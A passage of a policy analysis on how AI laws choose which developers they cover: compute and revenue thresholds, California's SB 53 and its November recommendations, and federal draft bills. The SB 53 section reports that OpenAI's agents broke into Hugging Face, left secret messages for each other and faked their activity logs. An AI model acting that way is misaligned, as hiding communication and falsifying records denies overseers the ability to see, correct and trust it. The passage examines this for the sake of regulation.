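| Capability test for every model | Covered if the test finds the ability | Covered if the test finds the ability | After training |
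| Compute filter at 10^24, then a capability test | Covered if the test finds the ability | Covered if the test finds the ability | Duty to test: before training. Other duties: after |
| Designation by the European Commission | Possible, but difficult | Possible, but already covered by the presumption | After the Commission decides |

For the large company, a lower compute threshold works as well as a spending test today. The spending test will probably stay effective for longer, because better algorithms will eventually let such a company train its models with less than 10^25 FLOP too. For the start-up, only the triggers that involve testing or official judgement might work.

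### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

State officials say California's law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Judging by the law's text, he seems to have meant its threshold for incidents, although McCandlish of Anthropic later blamed its compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

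SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways.

| Kind of incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | No |
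| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reports of death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like the deception in the last row. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability. A regulator could reasonably have argued that OpenAI had to report the attack. The state evidently disagreed, and its Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to require a report of every cyber incident at an AI company.

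Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks the earlier bill would have covered the attack. Both bills use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so if Wiener is right, the threshold can't explain the difference in coverage. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, including cases where a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. While SB 53 was in the legislature, lawmakers narrowed some of its incident categories to cases that had caused harm.

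The compute threshold could also have exempted OpenAI from reporting the attack. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents only when they involve a frontier model, and encourages them to report incidents with smaller ones. If the models in the attack had taken less than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it even under a broader definition of an incident. Under the state's reading of the law, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have changed the outcome, but adding unauthorised access to outside computers to the list of incidents would have, provided that the models were above the threshold.

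The law still covered OpenAI despite the gap. A large frontier developer has to publish how it manages the risk of models getting around the developer's oversight, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

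### California's November recommendations

On November 18, California released recommendations that would greatly widen the law, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, which could close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

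The list sets no minimum for compute or revenue. Read literally, it covers the start-up and every company that has trained a small model to sort invoices. Testing all of them independently at every stage would require far more testers than California has. Two recent state laws set up a framework for organisations that verify AI safety and a registry of AI auditors, but both are new. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. It also treats the choice of which companies to cover as still open.

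Legislators will therefore probably need some kind of threshold when they turn the recommendations into a bill. A sensible version would give every developer a few basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and require continuous outside testing only for large companies and for models that do badly in a first test. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

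### Triggers in the federal bills

The main federal drafts combine compute with company size. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act as a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test. Anthropic's leaked bill uses 10^25 operations, probably with the size test from Anthropic's framework. The Great American AI Act would cover neither company in the table, while Anthropic's bill would probably cover the large one.

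The choice of trigger matters more as the proposed powers grow. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that Anthropic wants governments to be able to block dangerous models and to fine developers in proportion to their global revenue. A mistaken exemption under SB 53 means the public doesn't get a transparency report, but under Anthropic's proposal it could leave the government without the power to stop a release.

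The federal government may already be using a trigger that no statute defines. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Officials could apply such discretion to the start-up if they knew about it, however cheap chips became. But a developer can't find out in advance whether it is covered, and the public can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. The European Commission also has discretion, but it must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, and a developer can ask it to reconsider after six months.
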